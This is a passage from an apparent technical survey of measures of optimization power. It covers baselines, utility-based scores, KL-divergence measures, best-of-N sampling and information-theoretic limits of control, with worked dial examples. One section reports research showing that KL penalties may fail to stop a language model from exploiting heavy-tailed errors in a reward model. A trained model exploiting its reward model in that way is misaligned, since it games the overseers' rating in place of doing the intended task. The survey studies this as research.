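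To construct the baseline, he has to forget the friend's skill while keeping everything else he believes about streets and cars. Demski suspected that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, we can use the score to check a suspected agent but not to find one. *Robust Constraint*, an undated set of working notes, describes a similar choice. If the model of the world includes the agent, the agent's effects are already in the baseline; otherwise, someone has intervened in the model to remove the agent.

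One commenter on Demski's post didn't find this operation strange, because people judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the friend's place, and the comparison is meaningful. The person who replied agreed that this often works but doubted that anyone could turn it into satisfactory mathematics without already having a way to detect agents. The score also changes depending on whether one imagines a typical person, nobody, or a driver who turns at random.

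A possible way round the problem is to average over many starting conditions and remove nothing. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) takes the change in a system's score between the start and the end of a run, and subtracts the average change over a set of possible starting states. The result is the run's "counterfactual optimization":

(OP at the end − OP at the start) − average of the same difference over the set

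If the set of starting states includes every possible arrangement of the matter involved, very few arrangements contain a working agent, so the agent hardly affects the average. If the set includes only states in which the agent is present and working, the average already includes its success. For example, a dial that always moves to X7 raises its score by 1.91 bits on average over the eight starting positions. Subtracting that average from the rise in each run gives a counterfactual optimization of 3 − 1.91 = 1.09 bits for a run from X0 and 0 − 1.91 = −1.91 bits for a run from X7. The average over all eight starts is zero, although the dial reaches the best position every time. Someone must still decide which starting states to include, and the method still needs a baseline to calculate OP.

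Recent formal work sometimes leaves the choice of baseline to the user. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function that takes a power level, a goal and an initial distribution over world states, and returns a new distribution. At zero power it returns the initial distribution unchanged. The initial distribution must give every state a positive probability, which rules out the zero probabilities that cause problems for Armstrong's matching. The definition doesn't specify where this distribution comes from.

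### What an observer knows

If the baseline is somebody's beliefs, the score depends on how capable that person is. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that humans give little credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee might find it very hard. People who find a solution without effort treat it as likely to happen anyway. Yudkowsky thought that so many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress partly because they were measuring machines from a baseline that already included ordinary human intelligence.

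In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker concluded that if optimization is improbability, learning how a system works should make its results less optimized. People who write an optimization algorithm and know where it will end up would have to say that it isn't optimizing, and someone who knew everything would see no optimizers at all. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the same worry about an asteroid whose path astronomers can predict years in advance, and about Elon Musk, whose success with Tesla and SpaceX would not have surprised a good enough predictor.

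Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be *if there were no optimizer*. Someone who knows about the optimizer won't be surprised by the result, but the formula doesn't use that person's surprise. Replies to the asteroid example made the same point, since without the asteroid there would have been no collision.

The tidying robot shows that Altair is right about the formula. The 11 bits don't come from doubt about the robot. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would stay untidy without it, and lowers the baseline probability of a tidy room to one in a million, the robot's score rises to 20 bits.

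Complete knowledge still causes a problem, but a different problem from the one Baker described. If the owner knows exactly what would happen without the robot, the baseline puts all its probability on that outcome, and the robot's score can only be 0 or infinite, however many outcomes there are. The score is 0 if the known outcome is at least as good as the actual result, as when the room would have become tidy anyway. It is infinite if the known outcome is worse, as when the robot tidies a room that would have stayed untidy, because the baseline gives a tidy room probability zero. A finite score above zero requires either uncertainty about the world without the system or real randomness in it.

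One participant suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment. The experimenter sets up the same messy room many times, sometimes with the robot and sometimes without it, and records what happens. With enough repetitions, the frequency of tidy rooms without the robot gives the baseline, so nobody has to rely on their beliefs to estimate it. This works well for robots and dials but not for something that happened once, like the evolution of life on Earth. The frequencies also depend on what the experimenter keeps the same between trials. If only the location of the dirty socks changes, the outcomes will vary less than if the owner is sometimes at home.

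Baker objected that Altair's reply was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would be a poor start for atomic theory. Altair answered that the score measures optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. On his account, a system is optimizing when its state moves up an ordering. Another participant pointed out that length seems to belong to the object, while the score depends partly on the observer's picture of what might have happened. That participant thought there was probably a correct default distribution, but that finding it was "the entire problem".

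Physics also leaves things out of its accounts. According to *Agency in Physics* (2020), when a textbook considers what happens if we compress a gas, the agent is whatever system the account leaves unexplained. The physics is the same whether the gas is compressed by a hand on a piston or by wind pushing air down a mountainside, and only the description treats the hand as free. This makes the missing optimizer in Yudkowsky's baseline seem less peculiar, but the baseline still depends on a choice of description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency itself depends on such a choice.

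Demski's own proposal lets observers keep their actual beliefs, including everything they know about the agent. Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if, when she learns what he chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. For example, if Bob has peeked at a hidden coin and the goal is to guess how it landed, Alice should copy his guess. She needs only beliefs about how his choices relate to the world.

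This test gives a yes or no, not a number. Demski hoped to recover degrees by asking which of two people Alice would follow if she knew both their choices. A commenter found a case in which these comparisons don't form a consistent ranking. Bob guesses the coin correctly three times in four, Carol guesses it correctly 99 times in 100, and Dave raises a flag only when Carol is wrong. Alice follows Carol over Bob. She also follows Bob over Dave, because Dave's flag alone reveals nothing about the coin. But she doesn't always follow Carol over Dave, because she should reverse Carol's guess whenever the flag goes up.

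### Where narrow targets get their narrowness

*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* questions the idea, common to all these baselines, that an optimizer hits a small target. It discusses Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of states from a much wider range of starting points. The post points out that an arbitrary space of configurations has no standard notion of size. Probability is the natural substitute, but a successful optimizer makes its target probable, so the target is not small by that measure. For example, the machine that always turns the dial to X7 hits only one of eight positions, but that position has probability 1 when the machine is running.

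In the discussion, one of the post's writers argued that such descriptions are often convincing mainly because of the word "narrow", and that the narrowness often comes from how someone has described the space. The dial's description has independent support, because anyone can switch the machine off and count how often X7 comes up. The description of the printer's twenty digits has no such support unless the printer would otherwise have printed random digits.

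A reader suggested measuring the target by its probability if the agent were absent or acted at random. The writer answered that the probability without the agent is easy to find when an observer isn't sure whether an optimizer is present. The observer's beliefs then already include a distribution for the case in which it is absent. Once the observer is certain that it is present, its absence has probability zero, and ordinary conditional probability no longer supplies a baseline. The observer could keep using the old baseline, as Altair's reply implies, but an observer who was certain from the start doesn't have one.

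Two of the post's writers accept that the list of outcomes is as subjective as the probabilities. In their view, only one history of the world actually happens, and the others are "possible" only relative to someone's knowledge. They don't consider this subjectivity a defect, because they want a theory of optimization to help predict what systems will do.

### The case for a simplicity prior

Others have looked for an objective baseline. The best developed candidate gives more probability to outcomes that short computer programs can produce. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested one such baseline, the Solomonoff prior, in 2008. Each program of n bits contributes 2^(−n) to the probability of its output, so the output of an n-bit program can score at most n bits.

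This handles a case that counting gets wrong. Another reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. In the second, the bits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Only two outputs solve the first task, so counting scores it at 9,999,999 bits. The song scores lower because many more files would sound pleasant. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, while writing a good song is hard. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating bits are harder to find by trying outputs at random, and that they seem easy to us only because we see the short program without effort.

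A simplicity prior assigns higher baseline probability to outputs that short programs can produce. If a 500-bit program can produce the alternating output, that output scores at most 500 bits. The number 0 also has a very short program, so Armstrong's printer would score little with either ten digits or twenty.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant defended simplicity as an objective standard. An ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid water, and the participant argued that this difference does not depend on what anyone knows about the water. They proposed that a system is being objectively optimized when its shortest description gets shorter. Like entropy, however, description length does not depend on the preference ordering.

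Simplicity does not remove all choice either, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching from one universal language to another changes any score by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. That hardly matters for a score in the millions, but it can easily exceed the dial's whole range of 3 bits. Hibbard (2008) found a related problem in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments. The measure is unbiased only if one restricts which universal machines may define simplicity. Also, no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given output, so nobody can calculate the exact baseline.

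A baseline that favors simple outcomes may itself do some optimization. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem are, under certain conditions, more likely to be simple. Sampling candidates at random with a preference for simple ones may therefore be an effective way to optimize. If they are right, sampling from a simplicity prior will often find good solutions, and a system that finds the same solutions will score few bits.

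## Measures that use utilities or divergence from the baseline

A score based on a ranking gives the second-best of three outcomes the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes it as unnatural for a state's degree of optimization to depend only on its place in an ordering. Utilities record how much better one outcome is than another, so several people have tried to build them into the score. This is difficult because utilities have no fixed zero or unit.

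### The rate of change of expected utility

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair proposed measuring how fast a system raises expected utility. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant power to produce exponential growth, because optimizers tend to improve themselves and so get increasing returns.

Let E(t) be expected utility at time t. Its rate of change, E′(t), has the right sign, but a constant rate produces growth in a straight line. Dividing by E(t) gives exponential growth, but then a system whose expected utility is negative and falling gets a positive score. Altair tentatively settled on

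OP = E′(t) / |E(t)|

although he thought the absolute value looked ad hoc. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, adapted the formula to a single action. If Q is the baseline, P the distribution of outcomes that the action produces, and u the utility function, then

OP = (E_P[u] − E_Q[u]) / |E_Q[u]|

Suppose the machine's utility for each dial position is that position's index. The undisturbed dial has an expected utility of 3.5, so forcing it to X7 scores (7 − 3.5)/3.5 = 1. If we add 100 to every utility, the score falls to 3.5/103.5, or about 0.03. If we subtract 3.5 from every utility, the formula divides by zero. The machine makes the same choices in all three cases.

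Altair defended the idea of a natural zero for utility by arguing that nobody would describe stubbing a toe as worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car as worth 1,002,000. He suggested that zero is the point at which an optimizer has no resources left and can't do anything. He accepted that a natural zero would give utility more structure than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do. Choices between gambles couldn't reveal where the zero lies, so an observer would have to find it some other way.

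A reader suggested dividing by a standard deviation instead, which removes the need for a zero. The score is the expected utility of the system's choice minus the average for all its options, divided by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities. If the machine can set the dial to any of the eight positions, the standard deviation is 2.29 and choosing X7 scores 1.53. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change this score. But if we also list eight strengths of spin as options, the standard deviation shrinks and the same choice scores 2.16.

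### The share of expected utility above the worst outcome

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep Yudkowsky's formula and weight each outcome by its utility. They called the result "Yudtility". Instead of asking how much baseline probability lies on outcomes at least as good as x, it asks how much of the baseline's expected utility comes from them. To avoid needing a zero, it measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

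OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ Q(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over y at least as good as x ÷ Σ Q(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

On the dial, X7 supplies 7 of the 28 total units, so it scores 2 bits. X6 and X7 together supply 13, so X6 scores 1.11 bits.

This formula doesn't solve the problem of the three outcomes. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the best and second-best make up the whole total, and the second-best scores 0 whatever its utility. The best outcome's score does change, but strangely, it falls as the second-best gets worse. If the three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities 0, 9 and 10, the best scores 0.93 bits. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, it scores only 0.14 bits, although reaching it instead of the second-best now matters much more.

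MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for another reason, arguing that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily small. Under their formula, such an outcome raises the score. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 to the dial, X7 rises from 2 bits to 2.995 and X6 from 1.11 to 1.996. As the added outcome gets worse, the scores approach the 3 and 2 bits that the ranking alone gives, and so lose the information about differences between the other utilities that the formula was meant to add.

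Measuring utilities from the baseline's average doesn't help either, because the total in the denominator is then zero.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a way to express utility itself in bits. Efficient codes give likely outcomes short descriptions, so Wentworth turned a utility function into a probability model in which better outcomes are more likely:

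M(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

Describing x in a code built for this model takes −log₂ M(x) bits, which equals a constant minus u(x). Raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average description length. For example, someone building a house makes the world easier to describe in a code in which only worlds with a house have short descriptions.

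For the dial, the constant is log₂ 255, or 7.99. The undisturbed dial takes 4.49 bits to describe on average, and a dial at X7 takes 0.99, so forcing it to X7 saves 3.5 bits. Doubling the utilities doubles the saving to 7 bits. These bits are just units of utility, so we can't use them to compare systems with different goals.

The equivalence still implies that a system can optimize in two ways, because the average description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus their KL divergence from the model. The machine that spins the dial until it reaches the upper half saves 2 bits. One bit comes from making the dial less random, and the other from bringing the distribution of its outcomes closer to the model. A system that can't reduce entropy can shorten the average description only by making the world resemble the model more closely.

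### Six requirements

After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted a utility-based measure to have. The measure takes a baseline, an action's distribution and a utility function, and returns a number.

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in any of the three make only small changes in the score.
2. *Scale.* Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
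3. *Shift.* Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. *Zero.* An action that leaves expected utility at the baseline's level scores 0.
5. *Monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. *Linearity.* Tossing a coin to decide between two actions scores the average of their scores, and similarly for uneven odds.

Linearity makes it possible to give each outcome its own score and then average, just as entropy averages the surprise of individual outcomes.

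The seventh requirement, an informal one, was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about expected utility directly. A weird measure would be brittle; for example, it might change when someone adds an impossible outcome.

| Measure | Continuity | Scale | Shift | Zero | Monotonicity | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
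| Yudkowsky's, averaged | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share above the worst | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Altair's ratio | except at zero | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wentworth's bits saved | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Yudkowsky's measure isn't continuous, because a tie changes the ranking suddenly. If the utility of X5 rises gradually towards that of X6, the score of X6 stays at 2 bits until the two are equal, then drops to 1.42 bits.

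A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose someone who wants to maximize income can either take a menial job or get away with robbing a person at gunpoint, and the job pays more. Monotonicity gives the job the higher score, although the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that difficulty may be the right thing to measure, but people may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The reader's objection is the reverse of Armstrong's complaint that Yudkowsky's score measures difficulty and ignores value.

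### Why the six leave only expected utility

The six requirements together allow very little freedom. The proof takes four steps.

First, any distribution P is a mixture of distributions that each guarantee one outcome. Because the score is linear, P's score is the average Σ P(x)·v(x), where v(x) is the score when x is guaranteed.

Second, by monotonicity, v must rank all gambles in the same order as u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result then implies that v equals cu plus a constant, where c is a positive number.

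Third, the baseline has to score 0, which fixes the constant. The score must be

OP = c · (E_P[u] − E_Q[u])

Fourth, c may depend on the baseline and the utilities, but it has to cancel any change of scale. If the utilities triple, c must fall to a third of its value. It must also stay the same when a constant is added to every utility, and it must change smoothly. Conversely, any c with these properties gives a measure that meets all six requirements.

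The argument must exclude utility functions that rate every outcome equally, for which every action scores 0. Multiplying any utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers brings them as close as we like to such a function without changing the score. If these functions were included, continuity would force every score to be 0.

For a fixed baseline and utility function, the six requirements determine the ratio between the scores of any two actions. Forcing the dial to X7 raises expected utility by 3.5, and forcing it to X4 by 0.5, so X7 must score seven times as much as X4. Yudkowsky's measure gives them 3 bits and 1 bit, so it does not meet all six requirements.

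The result does not determine how c varies between baselines and between goals, which we need to know to compare different systems. One option is to divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities. X7 then scores 0.5, but adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 reduces this to 0.003. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline gives X7 a score of 1.53, which impossible outcomes do not affect. However, this fails when the baseline assigns probability 1 to a single outcome, because the standard deviation is then zero.

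No choice of c avoids both faults. If the baseline allows only one outcome, that outcome's utility can't set the scale, because adding a constant can turn it into any number. The scale must then depend on outcomes that the baseline rules out. Linearity requires c to be independent of the action, so the scale can't depend only on the outcome that the action achieves. Some outcomes that neither the baseline nor the action can produce must therefore affect the score.

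MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel described their result more cautiously, as moderately strong evidence that a measure meeting the first six requirements will fail the seventh. They also doubted the project itself, because utility functions may already be the right measure of optimization. Utility functions rate outcomes directly, whereas a probability is not yet a measure of information. They thought it might be better to start with a practical use for the measure than with an analogy to Shannon's work.

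### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, suggested giving up linearity. His idea starts from disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal. The optimization achieved is the least disturbance that would have been enough for a result at least as good. If we measure disturbance by KL divergence from the baseline, the score is

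G(P) = the smallest D(P′‖Q) among all P′ with E_P′[u] ≥ E_P[u]

Suppose the machine gives the dial an even chance of stopping at X7 or X4. This distribution has a divergence of 2 bits and an expected utility of 5.5. To find the score, we need the distribution closest to the baseline that also reaches 5.5. It has the form

P′(x) = Q(x)·e^(k·u(x)) / Σ Q(y)·e^(k·u(y))

where k is just large enough to reach the required expected utility. Here k is 0.46, which makes each position 1.59 times as likely as the one below it. The probabilities run from 0.015 for X0 to 0.379 for X7, and the divergence is 0.60 bits. The machine therefore earns 0.60 bits, and the other 1.40 bits of disturbance were what MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call "wasted motion".

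The machine that spins until it reaches the upper half also has an expected utility of 5.5. It changes the dial's distribution by only 1 bit, but it gets the same score of 0.60.

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score | KL divergence | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X4 for certain | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.03 |
| X5 for certain | 5 | 1.42 | 3 | 0.32 |
| X6 for certain | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.01 |
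| X7 for certain | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Even chance of X7 or X4 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Spin until the upper half | 5.5 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of X7 or X0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

When an outcome x is certain, Garrabrant's score never exceeds Yudkowsky's. Restricting the baseline to outcomes at least as good as x gives a distribution whose expected utility is at least u(x) and whose divergence from the baseline equals Yudkowsky's score. Garrabrant's score is the smallest divergence that achieves an expected utility of at least u(x), so it can't be higher.

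The minimization predates Garrabrant's proposal. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) measured the resources an agent uses to gain utility as KL divergence from an initial policy. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) pointed out that maximizing utility within a limit on divergence is the same problem as minimizing divergence for a required utility. Garrabrant used this minimum divergence to score what an agent has achieved.

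The score depends on the baseline, but it depends on the utilities only through how they rank gambles, so multiplying the utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. Splitting an outcome into finer ones with the same utility doesn't change it either, provided the finer outcomes divide the original's baseline probability among them, because the distribution that reaches a given expected utility with the least divergence from the baseline multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

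Without linearity, the score of a gamble need not equal the average of its outcomes' scores. For example, X7 scores 3 bits when certain and X4 scores 0.03 bits. Their average is 1.52 bits, but an even chance of the two scores 0.60 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without the information content of single outcomes.

The scores also don't add across independent problems. Suppose the machine sets one dial to X7 and another to X4, and its utility is the sum of the two indices. The dials' separate scores total 3.03 bits, but their joint score is only 1.20 bits, because tilting both dials moderately, to an expected utility of 5.5 each, would have given the same expected total utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought requirements for sequences of actions were the most promising direction for further work, but they didn't formulate any.

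### Losses and the order of the arguments

*Optimisation Measures* reverses the divergence to D(Q‖P′), with the baseline first. The even chance of X7 or X4 then scores 0.62 bits instead of 0.60, but getting X7 for certain scores infinity, because P′ gives zero probability to positions that the baseline allows.

Putting the baseline first also makes the score sensitive to impossible outcomes. Suppose we add an impossible outcome with a utility of seven million. P′ can now match the expected utility of getting X7 for certain by giving this outcome a probability of one in two million and leaving everything else almost unchanged. Forcing the dial to X7 then scores less than a millionth of a bit. With the order D(P′‖Q), the divergence is infinite if P′ gives any probability to an outcome that the baseline rules out, so X7 still scores 3 bits.

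As defined so far, G gives 0 to every action that lowers expected utility. To score losses, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured the least disturbance needed to get from the action's result back to something as good as the baseline:

L(P) = the smallest D(P‖P′) among all P′ with E_P′[u] ≥ E_Q[u]

The final score is G minus L, and at least one of the two is always zero.

If the action leads to a single certain outcome x, the divergence is −log₂ P′(x), so the P′ that minimizes it keeps as much probability as possible on x and moves the rest to the best outcome. For X0, P′ must move half the probability to X7 to bring expected utility back to 3.5, so the loss is 1 bit. The losses for X1, X2 and X3 are 0.78, 0.51 and 0.19 bits.

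For losses, the starting distribution has to come first in the divergence. If the order were reversed, P′ could use only outcomes that the action allows. Someone who has fixed the dial at X0 could then never get back to 3.5, so the loss would be infinite. The formula for losses is also sensitive to impossible outcomes. If the seven-million outcome is on the list, a tiny chance of it is enough to make up for the loss, and the measured loss from fixing the dial at X0 is less than a millionth of a bit. This result is weird by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own example, although they called the measure "not obviously weird".

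For systems that lower utility deliberately, they mention another way to score a decrease, which is to find the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as badly. If we calculate this as D(P′‖Q), fixing the dial at X0 scores −3 bits, the opposite of the score for X7, and impossible outcomes don't affect the score.

### Rare outcomes with enormous utility

An outcome that is merely very unlikely can still allow a large gain in expected utility with little divergence from the baseline, if its utility is high enough. Suppose the undisturbed dial has a one in a billion chance of triggering a prize with a utility of one million. Raising that chance to 3.5 in a million adds 3.5 to expected utility, as much as forcing the dial to X7 does, but diverges from the baseline by only 0.00004 bits. Forcing the dial to X7 therefore scores 0.00004 bits instead of 3.

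Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. If utility has a heavy tail under the baseline, any chosen average can be reached by a distribution whose divergence from the baseline is arbitrarily close to zero. To raise the average by about c, the distribution gives values above a very high threshold t a probability of about c/t. The divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, so Garrabrant's score is zero for every finite gain. If the tail is light, a limit on divergence also limits the average, and a divergence near zero allows only a small gain.

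The theorem comes from research on how companies train language models to get high ratings from a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The training usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the ratings. The theorem implies that this penalty may not work if the errors are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this problem by examining the ratings that two models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high ratings. Mixing the highest-rated one they found into a model's output 1% of the time would have required about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average rating by less than 0.03. Texts with extreme ratings were too rare under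 that baseline to raise the average much without a large divergence.

One could also replace KL divergence with another measure of disturbance, such as Wasserstein distance. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) gives examples of policies that all have infinite KL divergence from a starting policy, although some look much closer to it than others. For instance, if the undisturbed dial always stopped at X0, moving it to either X1 or X7 would give infinite KL divergence. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that moves by how far it moves, so it would be 1 for X1 and 7 for X7.

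This requires specifying how far apart the outcomes are. If the distances are differences in utility, the least movement needed to reach a given expected utility equals the gain in expected utility, so Garrabrant's measure reduces to the quantity it was supposed to improve on.

### The best of N random draws

A simple optimizer draws N outcomes from the baseline and keeps the best. Developers often use this method with language models, generating several answers and returning the one that a reward model rates highest. If outcomes vary continuously, without ties, we can calculate the method's optimization power and its divergence from the baseline exactly.

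Let s be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the outcome kept. For a single draw, s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it is the smallest of N such values. The average of −ln s is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, so the average optimization power is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / ln 2 bits

For the divergence, we need to know how much more likely the method makes each outcome than the baseline does. An outcome is the best of N if any one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 are all worse, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(N−1). The ratio is therefore N(1 − s)^(N−1). Averaging its logarithm over the outcomes that the method keeps gives

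D = log₂ N − (N − 1)/(N ln 2) bits

because the average of ln(1 − s) is −1/N.

| Draws | Average optimization power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 8.56 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.83 | 18.56 |

For large N, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit to each column, and the gap between the columns settles at 2.27 bits. Of this gap, 1.44 bits is the average score of a single random draw.

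Both columns depend only on the ranking, whereas Garrabrant's score also depends on the utilities. If utility rises evenly with an outcome's percentile under the baseline, the best of 1,024 draws scores 8.56 bits, which is nearly all of its divergence from the baseline. If utility instead rises by the same amount every time s halves, the same method scores only 6.48 bits, because a distribution that diverges less from the baseline can match its average utility by putting more probability on the very best outcomes.

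Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula is only an upper limit when outcomes are discrete. Researchers had often treated it as exact for language models. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit, but the value the formula gives grows without limit as the number of draws increases. On the dial, the best of 1,024 draws is almost certainly X7, so the divergence is 3 bits, while the formula gives 8.56. The formula is nearly exact when each outcome is so rare that the N draws are unlikely to include the same one twice.

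Exchanging the arguments of the divergence changes the result greatly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for both orders, and with the baseline first the limit is N − 1 − ln N nats, or 1,466 bits for 1,024 draws. This limit is so large because the method almost never keeps the poor outcomes that the baseline produces about half the time.

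*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses the upper limit to calculate how far the best of N draws is from the exponentially weighted distribution when a model produces long sequences.

### Optimizers with a power setting

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* treats power as an input, k, to the optimizer. At k = 0, the optimizer must leave the initial distribution unchanged. As k increases, the expected value of the goal must never fall. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any value below the best possible must approach 1, and the expected value must approach the best possible.

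The last two conditions are equivalent when values are bounded, but they differ when values have no upper limit. A rule could then leave nearly all the probability on worthless outcomes and still raise the average through a tiny chance of something ever more valuable, much like the distributions that Kwa and colleagues constructed. The condition on probability excludes such rules.

The paper's main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e^(k·u(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting distributions are the ones that achieve Garrabrant's minimum, so we can convert k into bits. On the dial, k = 0.46 gives a divergence of 0.60 bits and k = 1 gives 1.50 bits. As k increases, the divergence approaches 3 bits.

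The conversion depends on the units of utility, since doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling k. It also applies only to this optimizer. The definition also allows a rule that puts all the probability on one best outcome as soon as k is above zero, so k = 0.001 and k = 1,000 both force the dial to X7. Replacing k with k² in any optimizer produces another optimizer that meets the conditions. The paper can leave the scale unspecified because it examines only what happens to human values as an agent's power grows without limit.

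## The information an optimizer needs in order to narrow outcomes

The scores considered so far depend on what a system achieves, not on the information it needs to achieve it. Suppose a machine can turn the dial by any number of positions but has no sensor to detect where the dial is. If all eight positions were equally likely before the turn, they remain equally likely afterwards, so the machine doesn't make the dial's position more predictable. A lead weight inside the dial has no sensor either, but it brings the dial to X7 every time. Information theory explains this difference and gives a limit on how far a system can narrow outcomes without observing anything.

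### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove from a system. Let X be the state before the controller acts, C the action it takes, and X′ the state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the limit is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action. It is zero for a *blind* controller, which acts the same way whatever the state, and positive for a *sighted* one. These names come from *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem. Engineers call the two kinds open-loop and closed-loop control.

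ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that a blind controller can achieve with the available actions, across all distributions of starting states. For the lead weight it is 3 bits, because the weight moves all eight positions to the same one. For turns of the dial it is 0, because a turn only rearranges the positions. Choosing actions at random can't improve on the best fixed action, because it adds uncertainty about which action the controller took.

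In the simplest case, a controller has to set an unknown bit to 0, and it can only leave the bit alone or flip it. Both actions are reversible, so neither can turn two possible values into one. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a controller that can't observe the bit always leaves 1 bit of entropy. A controller that can observe it flips it only if it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. This controller observes 1 bit and removes 1 bit, which is the limit. If it had an action that forced the bit to 0 from either value, it wouldn't need to observe the bit.

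The entropy has moved into the controller, whose record still holds the bit's old value. The proof from 2000 uses this fact, treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole with constant entropy.

Four years later, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof, which treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes some action c. The starting states on those occasions have their own distribution, and the result is the same as if a blind controller that always takes c had started from that distribution. Therefore

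H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ ΔH_blind

Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_blind

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and we can replace H(X′|C) with H(X′). Adding I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) to both sides gives the bound.

ΔH_blind has to cover every starting distribution because the states that lead to one action may be distributed differently from the states overall. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a game in which the state is a five-bit string and the controller names one. If the two match, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random.

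Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A sighted controller observes 1 bit, names the right string and removes the full bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. If we used this entropy reduction of −2.48 bits as ΔH_blind, the bound would wrongly imply that every controller with 1 bit of information must raise the entropy. The correct value is 0, which a blind controller achieves when the starting state is certain.

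The bound also lets us infer from results alone that a controller is observing something. In a milder version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the state unchanged, and ΔH_blind is 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The bound implies that it has at least 1.17 bits of information about the state, although it actually has 4. The estimate can be exact in the harsher game. If every starting string ends in 1, the same controller removes 4 bits, and since ΔH_blind is 0, it must have observed at least 4.

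### Wasted observations

A controller can also reduce entropy by much less than the amount of information it observes. The machine that spins the dial once if it shows X3 or lower observes 1 bit (which half the dial is in), but reduces the entropy by only 0.19 bits because each spin adds randomness.

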